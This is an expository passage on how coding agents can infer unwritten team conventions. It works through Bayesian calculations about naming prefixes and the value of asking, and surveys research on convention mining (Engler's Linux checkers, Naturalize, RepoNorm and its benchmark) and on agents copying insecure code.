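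The agent must also notice that there is something to ask about. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) staged 34 interviews in which software engineers and experts in other fields described products they wanted, with Ferrari as the analyst. The researchers collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous and judged whether clarifying each one had revealed something unstated. It had in 91% of cases with the software engineers and 96% with the other experts. An art historian, for instance, had not mentioned that many of the pictures the new system needed existed only on paper. This came out when the analyst, wrongly assuming the pictures were digital, asked whether the files were in .jpg or .tiff format.

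Ferrari and colleagues did the classifying themselves and warned readers not to treat the percentages as confirmation of their theory. The percentages also exclude ambiguities the analyst never noticed, which are the dangerous ones because nothing signals that a plausible interpretation is wrong. One customer, an expert in public administration, used the word "program" for an administrative office. An agent that reads "remove" in its most common sense could similarly misinterpret it and have no reason to ask.

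### Many rules fit the same examples

The second doubt comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), as Saul Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined somebody who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit "quus" as well as they fit "plus". Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant "plus".

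The eight network functions in the invented repository, all of which begin with `fetch_`, raise the same difficulty. Here are four rules that fit all eight and disagree about later cases:

| What `fetch_` might mark | Use it for reading a file on disk? | Use it for a slow calculation in memory? | Use it for a network call added in 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to the network | No | No | Yes |
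| Any read from outside the program's memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anything that may keep the caller waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to the network, in code written before 2030 | No | No | No |

In one version of this problem, the team has a definite rule and the agent cannot tell which. In Kripke's deeper version, there may be no fact about whether the team's rule covers files on disk, if nobody on the team has ever thought about them. If the agent asked, the team would then be deciding the matter for the first time.

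Kripke answered that a person counts as following a rule when the community accepts their answers as correct. He attributed this view to Wittgenstein, though few commentators agree with the attribution. The view is disputable as an account of arithmetic, but it suits naming conventions well because the right prefix for a new function is the one the team would accept. Lewis's definition of convention also rests on what people expect of one another. Writing the rule down would not settle every case either. An agent given the rule "Use `fetch_` for network calls" still couldn't tell from it whether to use the prefix for a function that usually returns a cached result.

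The practical reply to the sceptic is that learners never start by treating all rules as equally likely. Programmers who invent prefixes don't think of rules as bizarre as the one about 2030, so a model trained on programmers' writing has little reason to expect one. When a learner favours the same kinds of rules as the people who made the convention, a few examples can be enough to learn it.

This reply has a precise limit. If two rules predict the examples equally well, the examples do not change their relative probability:

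P(rule A | examples) / P(rule B | examples) = P(rule A) / P(rule B).

An agent that starts out thinking the "network" rule is three times as likely as the "outside memory" rule will still think so after any number of examples if they are all network calls. To distinguish the rules, it needs a case on which they disagree, such as a function that reads a file.

The reply also fails when a team's conventions are not the ones outsiders would find natural. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test designed to keep language models from relying on what seems natural. It uses 48 arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in training data. Some are ordinary instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, turned into unannounced rules of a community. A model that follows these norms must have learned them from how the community behaves.

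### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a set of examples should change an agent's beliefs. A simpler question than the one in the table is whether the team has a rule that network functions begin with `fetch_`, or its developers pick `fetch_` or `get_` as they please. The calculation assumes that the agent gives the rule a 10% chance of existing before seeing any examples. It also assumes that developers use `fetch_` 95% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

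The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Each function that begins with `fetch_` multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, because such a name is 1.9 times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. Each network function that begins with `get_` multiplies them by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds that the rule exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
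| Eight of eight use `fetch_` | 1.9⁸ = 169.8 | 18.9 | 95% |
| Seven of eight use `fetch_` | 1.9⁷ × 0.1 = 8.9 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Eight of eight, but all copied from two originals | 1.9² = 3.6 | 0.40 | 29% |

One exception lowers the probability from 95% to 50%, because exceptions are rare under a strict rule. The agent would need to see twelve conforming functions alongside that one exception to get back above 95%. If developers followed the rule only 80% of the time, an exception would matter less, lowering the probability from 83% with eight out of eight conforming to 54% with seven out of eight.

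The last row of the table depends on whether the examples are independent. Suppose a developer wrote two functions, then made six more by copying them and changing the address each one calls. The six copies repeat the original choice, so by themselves they add no evidence about whether the team has a rule. They may add a little if reviewers looked at the names and let them stand, so the true figure lies between 29% and 95%. Anyone who mines conventions from code faces the same problem.

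Coding agents could make it worse. If two early functions happened to begin with `fetch_`, one agent might imitate them in six more. The next agent would see the prefix on all eight functions, and if it treated them as independent, it would be 95% sure of a rule that no person had adopted. In time people might come to rely on the pattern, which would make it a real convention, but one the agents had started rather than discovered.

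### When to ask

An agent that is unsure can ask. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of that error and *q* the cost of putting the question to somebody. If the agent goes ahead, it can expect to lose *p* × *C*. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it loses *q*. It should therefore ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*.

Suppose a colleague asks the agent to tidy up the module with the eight network functions. Seven begin with `fetch_`, and the eighth is `get_invoice`. The agent should rename `get_invoice` if the rule exists, but otherwise the change would disturb other people's code for nothing. The probability of the rule is 50%, so either choice has an even chance of being wrong. If a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time and a question takes five minutes, guessing wastes 30 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With twelve conforming functions and the same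 exception, the chance of error falls to about 4% and the expected loss to just over two minutes, so the agent should rename the function without asking.

An agent can be unsure whether a rule exists and still be unlikely to make a mistake by following it. For example, when naming a new network function, the prefix `fetch_` is right if the rule exists and harmless if it doesn't, so the agent can use it without asking, even if the rule is only 50% likely to exist.

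Costs can also differ between mistakes, and then the most likely interpretation may not be the best one to act on. Say the agent is 95% sure that the colleague who asked for a remove button wants permanent deletion. If the agent builds an archive button and is wrong, somebody spends 20 minutes changing it. If it builds a delete button and is wrong, the lost records cost 2,000 minutes of work. The expected losses are:

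- archive: 0.95 × 20 = 19 minutes;
- delete: 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 minutes.

If the agent cannot ask, it should archive, although the colleague probably wanted deletion. If it can ask a question that takes five minutes of the colleague's time, it should, because 5 is less than 19. The general rule compares the loss from asking with the expected loss from the best action available without asking. Decision theorists call the agent's gain from a perfect answer the value of perfect information. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, define it as the extra utility an agent can expect from deciding with full instead of partial information.

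Real answers are often imperfect, which makes asking less valuable. A colleague who chooses names by feel may explain the rule poorly but answer better when asked to choose between two concrete names. However, a team can record an answer and reuse it, so a question that would settle ten later decisions of the same sort may be worth asking even when the expected loss on the present task is small. Benchmarks can measure what asking achieves in practice.

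### Priors learned from other codebases

The 10% prior has a large effect on the results:

| Prior probability of a rule | Eight of eight | Seven of eight | Two originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 95% | 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 78% |

An agent could take its prior from other codebases. If it had studied a hundred similar projects and ten had a prefix rule for network functions, 10% would be a reasonable prior. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of this kind for human conversation, where people must learn both what words mean in general and what they mean to one particular partner.

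In the experiments behind their model, one person repeatedly describes odd shapes so that another can pick them out. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and after a few rounds say only "martini". In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions for the newcomer. They evidently treated the short name as an agreement with one person. In other studies, people who overheard only the later rounds often couldn't follow them. A coding agent that opens an old repository is in much the same position, because it sees the short names but missed the conversation that gave them their meaning and could not interrupt to check.

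The model has two levels. Θ stands for what the learner believes about the whole community, including how much its members differ. φₖ stands for the system of meanings that partner *k* uses, and Dₖ for what the learner has observed of that partner. Bayes' rule gives

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

For a coding agent, *k* can be a codebase. The first factor measures how well a proposed meaning of `fetch_` explains this repository, and the second measures how common that meaning is among codebases. In what statisticians call partial pooling, the agent stays close to the general meaning when it has little local evidence, and relies more on local evidence as it builds up. What the agent learns here also changes Θ slightly, and so changes what it expects of the next repository.

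Hawkins and colleagues note that the model could have more levels, for groups within a community. A doctor expects a colleague to understand "sclerotic aorta" but should not expect it of a patient. An agent might keep separate expectations for projects in different programming languages, or for different teams in one company. That would help with the archive buttons that several teams had built, because the agent could give more weight to buttons from the same team.

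Their model also lets the agent distinguish "network" from "outside memory" as the meaning of `fetch_` without seeing an example of `fetch_` on a file. A listener who assumes that a speaker is cooperative can learn from the words the speaker did not choose. If the repository's file-reading functions all begin with `load_`, then `fetch_` probably doesn't cover files, because if it did, the developers would probably have used it for some of those functions.

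Hawkins and colleagues also give recent observations more weight, because a partner may change over time. Suppose each function in the repository counts four-fifths as much as the one written after it, and seven of eight use `fetch_`. The probability of a rule is 46% if the exception is the oldest function, but only 8% if it is the newest. An old exception may date from before the rule, while a new one suggests that the team has dropped the rule or never had it. When conventions are stable, however, the discount throws away good evidence. Even if all eight functions used `fetch_`, the probability of a rule would be only about 62%.

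### Preferences left in the state of the world

These calculations treat names as a sample of people's choices. An existing codebase also shows what people have taken care not to damage. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied this idea with simulated robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In one example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Because the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it and probably wants it whole.

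The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers different sets of preferences θ that Alice might have. For each, it works out how likely her actions would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀, adding up all the routes she could have taken:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(route | θ), over all routes that end in s₀.

It looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely, and the robot then acts on a weighted sum of these and its explicit instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this with following the instructions alone and with penalising every change to the observed features of the world:

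| Situation | Instructions only | Penalise any change | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train moving on a track | Breaks it | Breaks it | Avoids it |
| Apples in a basket, no instructions | No useful behaviour | Does nothing | Picks apples |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit this | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
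| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The robot that penalised change broke the train to stop it from moving. A coding agent that tried to leave a repository unchanged could make a similar mistake, such as keeping a temporary workaround that the team was about to remove. An agent that infers what people care about can preserve those things and change the rest.

The distant vase is the most useful failure for thinking about conventions. Alice never had a reason to walk near it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact. Similarly, a repository with no file-reading functions holds no evidence about what to call one. When Shah and colleagues made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she would have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase. The uncertainty helped because it stopped the robot from relying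 too much on one history.

The longer the robot assumed Alice had been in the room, the stronger the evidence that she wanted the vase whole. But two apples picked over a very long period suggested that she didn't much want apples. Similarly, a naming pattern that has survived five years of edits is better evidence of a convention than one introduced last week, but a migration left half-finished for five years is poor evidence that anyone wants it finished.

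The robots operated in small grid worlds, and the researchers told them how those worlds worked and which features might matter. A real agent would have to work out both. The approach is appealing because its evidence requires no effort from anyone. As Shah points out in a later dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, most ways of teaching a machine what people want need a lot of expensive feedback even for simple tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the instructions, the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her than to combine the two.

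### Habit, legacy and obligation

In the room with the vase, the robot also concluded that Alice liked walking on carpet, because the routes that fitted the evidence usually crossed some, but she was only walking to a door. The same objection applies to learning conventions from examples in general, since a regular pattern may not be a rule that anyone has to follow. Developers may all write `fetch_` out of habit, because a code generator does it, or because they have kept an old name that no longer serves its purpose.

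People readily keep using old names. In a 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, speakers first called a picture "the shoe", then switched to "the pennyloafer" when the other pictures also showed shoes. Many kept saying "pennyloafer" after the other shoes were gone, even though "shoe" would have been enough. Someone who saw only the last round might think the speaker and listener had a rule of naming the exact type of shoe.

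The Bayesian model can account for habit in the probability it assigns to `fetch_` when there is no local rule. If programmers everywhere used `fetch_` for 80% of network functions, each example would be only 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 times as likely under a local rule as without one. Seeing the prefix on eight out of eight functions would then raise the probability of a rule from 10% to 31%. If habit alone produced 95% conformity, counting names could never distinguish habit from a rule, for the reason given in the discussion of Wittgenstein.

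People's reactions to exceptions are better evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss an ethnographic study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. When one man made much longer arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him. Their reaction shows that the practices are rules, though an observer interested only in hunting might conclude that much of the work was optional.

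In software, the matching evidence is a review comment that asks for a different name, or a later change that corrects one. Suppose an agent thinks habit and obligation are equally likely. Reviewers correct half of all violations if there is an obligation, while someone happens to rename 2% of them if there is only a habit. One corrected violation is then 25 times as likely under an obligation and raises its probability from 50% to 96%. One violation that passes review untouched lowers it to 34%. These rates are invented, but under similar assumptions a single correction can be stronger evidence than a long run of conforming names. Such evidence also helps with Gilbert's point that a convention may survive even though people often break it, because the agent can look at how reviewers treat violations as well as how many there are.

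How much the objection matters depends on the task. An agent that adds a function can usually treat a habit as a rule without doing harm. An agent that renames other people's functions or rejects their changes is enforcing the pattern, and needs evidence that the team would do the same. Even copying can be wrong if the pattern is a legacy one. If the team is trying to get rid of `get_` for network calls, each new function that uses the prefix this way gives the team more to clean up.

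### What arbitrary rules reveal about a community

Some of the Awá's practices, such as smoking the feathers, do not seem to improve the arrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. They stress that silly rules may still mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They argue that members of a group can watch whether people enforce a silly rule to learn whether those people would enforce an important one.

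They tested this by simulating groups of 100 members, some of whom punished violations while the rest never did. In each encounter, one member was the potential victim of a violation and another was a bystander. The rule held if the bystander was a punisher. The victim gained 1 if an important rule held and lost 1 if it did not, but silly rules did not affect the victim's payoff. Punishers lost a small amount each time they showed that they would punish. Members used Bayes' rule to estimate the share of punishers, and left if they no longer expected to benefit from staying. Silly rules added encounters without replacing any important ones.

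When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often. When members were much less certain and signalling was only a small burden, silly rules helped. About 75% of the groups in which nine encounters in ten were silly survived the whole test, with an average of 50 members, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In both cases, members of groups with many silly rules had learned the true share of punishers faster. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the work to agents that learn by trial and error and found that silly rules helped them learn both to enforce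 rules and to comply with them.

For a coding agent, this suggests that unrelated conventions can be evidence about each other. If a repository keeps its imports in alphabetical order and its commit messages in one format, somebody is probably checking such things, so a prefix pattern is more likely to be a rule. In the model of Hawkins and colleagues, the agent would learn how strict the community is as well as what its names mean. In a repository where nobody maintains import order, the agent would assign a lower prior to the prefix pattern being a rule.

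`fetch_` is not silly in this sense, because readers who rely on it are better off when others follow it, even though its form is arbitrary. Import order comes closer, at least where it doesn't affect how the program runs. So the simulation supports using trivial style rules as signs of how a team enforces its rules, but it is less relevant to conventions that carry meaning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe two mistakes a machine could make if it ignored the distinction between important and silly rules. It might expect all rules to vary equally from place to place, although silly rules can change for no reason and important ones usually don't. An agent should therefore be more confident that a new codebase checks permissions before deleting a record than that it uses the same prefixes as the last one. The machine might also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally valuable.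 When an agent can't satisfy all of a repository's rules at once, it should break the rule about import order before the rule that requires a warning when a function calls the network.

They leave open what happens when many machines join a group and ignore its silly rules. People might lose some of their evidence about whether the group's other rules still hold. If a team's coding agents put imports in any order and its reviewers stopped objecting, the team would find it harder to tell whether anyone was still checking the names.

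## Mining conventions from existing code

Since 2001, researchers have built programs that infer a project's unstated rules from its code. The basic method has stayed much the same. The program takes a candidate rule, finds the places in the code where it would apply, counts how many conform and reports the exceptions. The main change is that recent systems use a language model to propose candidate rules, while the first researchers wrote templates for them by hand.

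### Contradictions and counts in Linux

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in operating systems and decided that the hardest part was knowing which rules to check. Hundreds or thousands of developers had worked on Linux without much coordination. Their conventions had developed piecemeal, and hardly any were documented. The researchers therefore tried to infer the programmers' beliefs from their code.

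Some code implies a belief that the programmer must hold. In C, a pointer gives the location of some data. A null pointer gives no location, and following one will usually crash the program, so anyone who writes code to follow a pointer must believe that it isn't null. One Linux driver tested whether the pointer `card` was null and, if it was, followed it to print the card's number in an error message. The two lines contradict each other, so one of them is wrong, and a checker can report this without any other information about the driver.

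Other beliefs are ones that a programmer may hold. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. Developers choose which lock protects which variable, often arbitrarily, and rarely write it down. If a function changes a variable while holding a lock, its author may believe that the lock protects the variable, or the two may be together by coincidence. To tell which, the researchers took the template "lock L protects variable V", filled it with every possible pair, and counted how often the code conformed. They ranked the results with this statistic:

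z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule would apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, which they usually set at 0.9. The result, *z*, is how many standard errors the observed share is above the expected one. If 999 of 1,000 calls to `spin_lock`, which takes a lock, have a matching call to `spin_unlock`, which releases it, then z = (0.999 − 0.9)/√(0.09/1,000) = 10.4, and the one exception is probably a bug.

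| Candidate rule | Follow it | z |
|---|---|---|
| `spin_lock` needs `spin_unlock` | 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| Lock protects variable `a` (invented example from the paper) | 3 of 4 | −1.0 |
| Lock protects variable `b` (same example) | 1 of 3 | −3.3 |
| Network functions begin with `fetch_` | 8 of 8 | 0.9 |
| The same, in a repository ten times as large | 79 of 80 | 2.6 |

With p₀ at 0.9, *n* examples without an exception score √n/3, so a rule needs 36 of them to reach a score of 2. The eight `fetch_` functions fall well short, although the Bayesian calculation, which compared a rule with developers choosing a prefix at random, gave a rule a 95% probability. The statistic suits an operating system with thousands of similar calls better than a small repository.

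Engler and colleagues at first chose a cut-off, treated every rule that scored above it as true, and put all the violations in one pile. A low cut-off gave them too many false alarms and a high one left nothing of interest. They did better when they ranked the violations themselves and read down the list until the false alarms became too frequent. Their checkers found hundreds of errors, many of which the maintainers then fixed:

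| What the checker looked for | Evidence | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless tests for null | Contradiction | 205 | 40 |
| System code that directly follows a pointer supplied by a user | Contradiction | 35 | 19 |
| Pointers used without a test for failure | Counting | 195 | 37 |
| Memory used after the program has released it | Counting | 23 | 11 |
| A call without its usual partner | Counting | 23 | 11 |

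One of the errors the researchers considered worst came from two conflicting conventions. Many functions in Linux return null when they fail, but `seg_alloc` returned an error number encoded as a pointer, which callers had to detect with a special test called `IS_ERR`. One caller tested for null instead. If `seg_alloc` had failed, this caller would have treated the error number as a valid address and overwritten whatever was there. The researchers had not known about the `IS_ERR` convention. They discovered it when their checker flagged a different caller, which had correctly used `IS_ERR` and so had not tested for null. The checker could detect that the callers were inconsistent, but a person had to work out which one was wrong. The researchers then looked for other functions whose results were checked with `IS_ERR` by some callers but not others, and found five more errors among 295 calls.

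They used naming conventions to find other rules. Checking whether every function in Linux released memory would have taken too long, so they checked only those with names that contained words like "free" or "dealloc". A coding agent that looks for network functions by searching a repository for `fetch_` also relies on names, and will miss any function whose name doesn't contain that string.

### Naturalize and unspoken mores

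In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to style. They defined the "coding convention inference problem" as automatically learning the conventions that a codebase consistently uses. They divided conventions into laws, which a team states and enforces, and mores, which emerge from practice without anybody stating them. A team can configure an automatic formatter with its laws but not its mores, because it has no list of the mores.

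Teams spend a good deal of effort on both kinds. The researchers read 169 code reviews at Microsoft, in which developers comment on a colleague's change before accepting it. Somebody commented on a convention in 38% of them and on a name in 24%. In one review from February 2014, a reviewer objected that the names `res` and `str` were not descriptive enough, and the author changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

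Their program, Naturalize, was meant to catch such names before the review. Given `res`, a part of the program called a proposer collects other names that appear in similar surroundings elsewhere in the project. Naturalize puts each of these in place of `res` and scores the resulting piece of code, *y*:

s(y) = (1/N) log P(y)

*N* is the number of tokens in the code, where a token is a name, keyword or symbol. P(y) is the probability that a language model trained on the project assigns to that sequence of tokens. The model was far simpler than current ones and predicted each token from the four before it. Naturalize suggests a new name only if its score exceeds the original's by a set margin. Names that are common overall don't always score well. For example, `i` is very common in code but rarely follows the type `QueryResults`, so it would score badly as a replacement for `res`.

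A program that replaces surprising names could make all code look alike, and developers often choose a rare name because the code does something unusual. Allamanis and colleagues therefore followed a "sympathetic uniqueness principle" of keeping unusual names in unusual contexts. Before training, they replaced every name that occurred only once with the same placeholder, so the model learned where rare names tend to appear. If the placeholder scored best in a position, Naturalize kept the existing name. In tests with reasonable margins, it still suggested replacing about a fifth of the rare names.

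Naturalize also makes no suggestion where the code shows no consensus. In the Microsoft project, some empty functions had a space between their braces and others did not, so there was no convention to recommend. Withholding suggestions in such cases accounts for much of its accuracy. The researchers tested it on ten popular Java projects by training it on all the files but one and checking whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. When it made suggestions at half of the possible places, it was right 94% of the time. The test counts whatever the developers wrote as correct, so it is a fair measure of whether Naturalize learns their conventions but not of whether the names are good. Three of the researchers also judged suggestions for code in two of the projects, with two judges assigned to each suggestion. Both judges found the suggestion useful in only 50% of cases.

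They also sent 18 renamings to five projects, which accepted 14. In one disputed case, Naturalize suggested renaming a variable in the Java testing tool JUnit from `e` to `t`. A developer replied, "Renaming e to t is no improvement, because we should consistently use e." The researchers pointed to the places where JUnit used `t`, and the developers changed those instead. Naturalize had found a real inconsistency, but its fix followed common usage in JUnit's code and broke the project's stated rule. An agent that applied the suggestion without asking would have added another violation.

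Like the model of Hawkins and colleagues, Naturalize could combine local evidence with evidence from other projects, by averaging a model of one project with a model of many. Averaging improved its suggestions by about 10% for function calls and 3% for variables and types when it made suggestions at 60% of the possible places. The improvement was smaller when it made fewer suggestions.

Naturalize would have struggled with the `fetch_` rule in the invented repository. It treats each name as a single token and suggests only names that already exist in its training code, so it could not suggest `fetch_invoice` for a new function. A system also has to describe what code does before it can learn what a prefix means, but Naturalize uses only a few tokens of context at a time and could not connect a function's name to a network call ten lines further down.

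### RepoNorm on an example from Jinja

RepoNorm, the system that He and colleagues released in October 2026, uses a language model for this. It prepares a guide to a repository's norms before any coding task begins. Some norms come from documents and settings. It infers others from code, and He and colleagues demonstrate this with Jinja's filters, which are functions that transform a value inside a template:

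1. A language model reads the code in small units and describes what each does. It observes that `first`, which picks the first item of a sequence, and `random`, which picks any item, both return a special "undefined" value when the sequence is empty. They detect emptiness in different ways, so a search for identical code would not have matched them.
2. The model proposes a hypothesis that every filter which turns a sequence into a single value returns "undefined" when the sequence is empty.
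3. RepoNorm lists the functions in the file that holds the filters and inspects them, or a sample of them if there are too many. It marks each function as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it, irrelevant to it or unclear.
4. Five filters support it: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. Two contradict it, because `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty piece of text.
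5. The model narrows the hypothesis to filters that select an item from the sequence, which excludes `sum` and `join`, and RepoNorm checks the new version against the code.
6. RepoNorm looks in the change history for anything that bears on the rule. It finds that when developers moved a second version of `first` into the same file, they kept the "undefined" result.

RepoNorm then accepts the norm, rejects it or marks it for review. It can consider history in this decision but not rely on it alone. It also does not treat copies as independent evidence. `min` and `max` share a piece of code, so RepoNorm does not count their agreement as two separate choices. It also does not count `first` again at the location it was moved to.

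The fifth step needs some caution because anyone could raise a failing rule's score by redrawing its boundary to exclude the exceptions, much as "quus" fits every sum a person has already done. With five filters for and two against, the first hypothesis would score −1.6 on the z statistic. The narrower rule in Jinja is believable because a filter that picks an item has nothing to return when there are no items, while a sum of nothing is naturally zero. The language model judges whether such a boundary makes sense, which five examples could not establish by themselves. RepoNorm limits the risk by allowing only one such revision at this stage and one more in its final check.

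He and colleagues write a norm as

n = (r, s, c, e),

where *r* is the rule, *s* its scope (the files or parts of the code that it governs), *c* the condition under which it applies and *e* any exception. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", RepoNorm would extract the rule "use pytest", the scope of everything in the tests folder and the condition "when adding new tests", with no exception. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite every old test.

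The Tiktoken failure described earlier shows why a convention's scope matters. The request told the agent to keep the repair on the existing route to the encoder. The agent did so, but left the repair out of the new route. All the evidence for the convention was in the old route, but the convention applied to any code that sent such text to the encoder. Counting examples would not have helped, because there was only one, but the comment beside it gave a reason that applied equally to the new code.

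Each norm also has a grade: "required" if a document or an enforced setting makes it mandatory, "recommended" if a document advises it, and "observed" if only the code supports it. Jinja's changelog rule is "required", and its empty-input rule is "observed". The grades help an agent avoid treating a regularity as an obligation, although reviewers could still strictly enforce an observed norm.

### How much the mined norms helped

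To test the guides, He and colleagues built RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six Python repositories and 160 reference norms with automatic checks. Three models attempted every task, once with only the request and the repository and once with RepoNorm's guide as well:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with norms the request omitted | 52.07% → 61.28% | 50.12% → 55.81% | 43.36% → 49.68% |
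| Compliance with contribution norms | 33.82% → 49.19% | 32.15% → 43.39% | 25.28% → 33.28% |
| Compliance with behavioural norms | 96.46% → 96.03% | 94.75% → 93.77% | 87.60% → 90.28% |
| Tasks that passed the functional tests | 59.50% → 68.60% | 44.63% → 52.07% | 30.58% → 36.36% |
| Tasks that passed the tests and met every norm | 3.31% → 8.26% | 2.48% → 4.96% | 0.83% → 1.65% |

Contribution norms cover how a change should be written and what should accompany it, such as formatting, tests and changelog entries. Behavioural norms cover what the program does and how other code can use it. Agents already met nearly all the behavioural norms, so the guide could do little to improve compliance with them. Automatically generated documentation of the same repositories did not consistently improve compliance. Agents apparently needed to know what the project expected of them as well as how its code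 worked.

Even with the guide, the best model passed the tests and met every norm on only ten tasks, compared with four without it, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure is strict because a single missed norm, such as a missing changelog entry, is enough to fail. Each task had about 8.5 applicable norms on average, and an agent with a 73% chance of meeting each one independently would meet them all only about 7% of the time.

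The guides were more accurate than complete. In a sample of 300 entries, 86% were correct in every detail, but the guides fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms. When an automatic reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms and precision fell to 75%. Naturalize had the same tradeoff between coverage and precision. A false norm is riskier for an agent than a missing one, which leaves it no worse off than before, because a false norm may lead it to make an unwanted change.

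All three coding models were small and inexpensive, and larger models might find more of the norms unaided. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to help write the reference norms, and GPT-6 Astra to judge precision. Human checks were somewhat reassuring, since two reviewers agreed with each other on 126 of 140 entries and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on 114 of those. A more serious limitation for understanding unstated conventions is that the experiment didn't separate norms inferred from code from norms copied from documents. The largest gains were in contribution norms, which projects often write down, as Jinja does. The results show that a prepared list of norms helps, but not how much of the help came from mining the code.

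### Old patterns and copied mistakes

Counting examples gives each one equal weight, regardless of why the programmer wrote it. In a commercial system, Engler and colleagues found code that checked whether a function called `GetFrame` had failed. An early version could fail, but a later version never returned to its caller, which made the check useless. Nobody updated the old calls, and developers copied the check into new ones. In Linux, developers had pasted one faulty fragment into twenty places, and a program that counted those places would find no exceptions to the pattern.

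Coding agents also copy faults. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at points where the original had once contained a memory-safety flaw. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions with the same request. In the first, similar code elsewhere in the project included a safeguard, such as a check that a position lies within a block of memory. In the second, that code was less secure. The share of secure results was higher in the first version, with an average gap of 35.4%, and the gap appeared with every model tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test with 96 small web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% compared with having no neighbouring code, so the size of the effect depends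 heavily on the setting.

The agents often knew enough to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what caused a choice, but the experiment supports this one because only the surrounding code had changed. Agents copied flaws more often when told to follow the existing style and less often when told to be careful about security, though they still copied some.

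A missing safeguard is not a convention, because omitting it works less well than including it. Before copying a pattern, an agent could therefore check whether the program would be worse if everyone followed it. The agent can safely follow the majority in using `fetch_`, which would make the program no worse, but it shouldn't copy a missing bounds test, however many examples it finds.

### Where the examples are

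Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran a closer test of learning conventions by studying choices where either option would work. They built a small task-management program and asked four agents to add a function that retrieves a task. The agents had six choices to make, such as whether to name a field `completed` or `is_completed`. With no relevant examples in the repository, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 trials. Current agents can evidently pick up a unanimous local convention from six examples, even against their own defaults.

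When the existing functions disagreed, agents usually followed the nearest code, which here was the functions that dealt with tasks. They adopted an option in 347 of 360 trials when only the three task functions used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three project functions did. The examples were evenly split in both cases, so their number can't explain the difference. Favouring the nearest code is often sensible because different parts of a program can have different conventions, but a convention meant for the whole program may then not spread from one part to another.

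Which file contained the examples sometimes mattered more than how many there were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a style for field names in 11 of 15 trials when one example of it appeared in the file that lists tasks, but never when two examples appeared in the files that create and update tasks. This is possibly because listing tasks is more similar to retrieving one than creating or updating them is, although another model showed no clear effect of placement on a similar choice.

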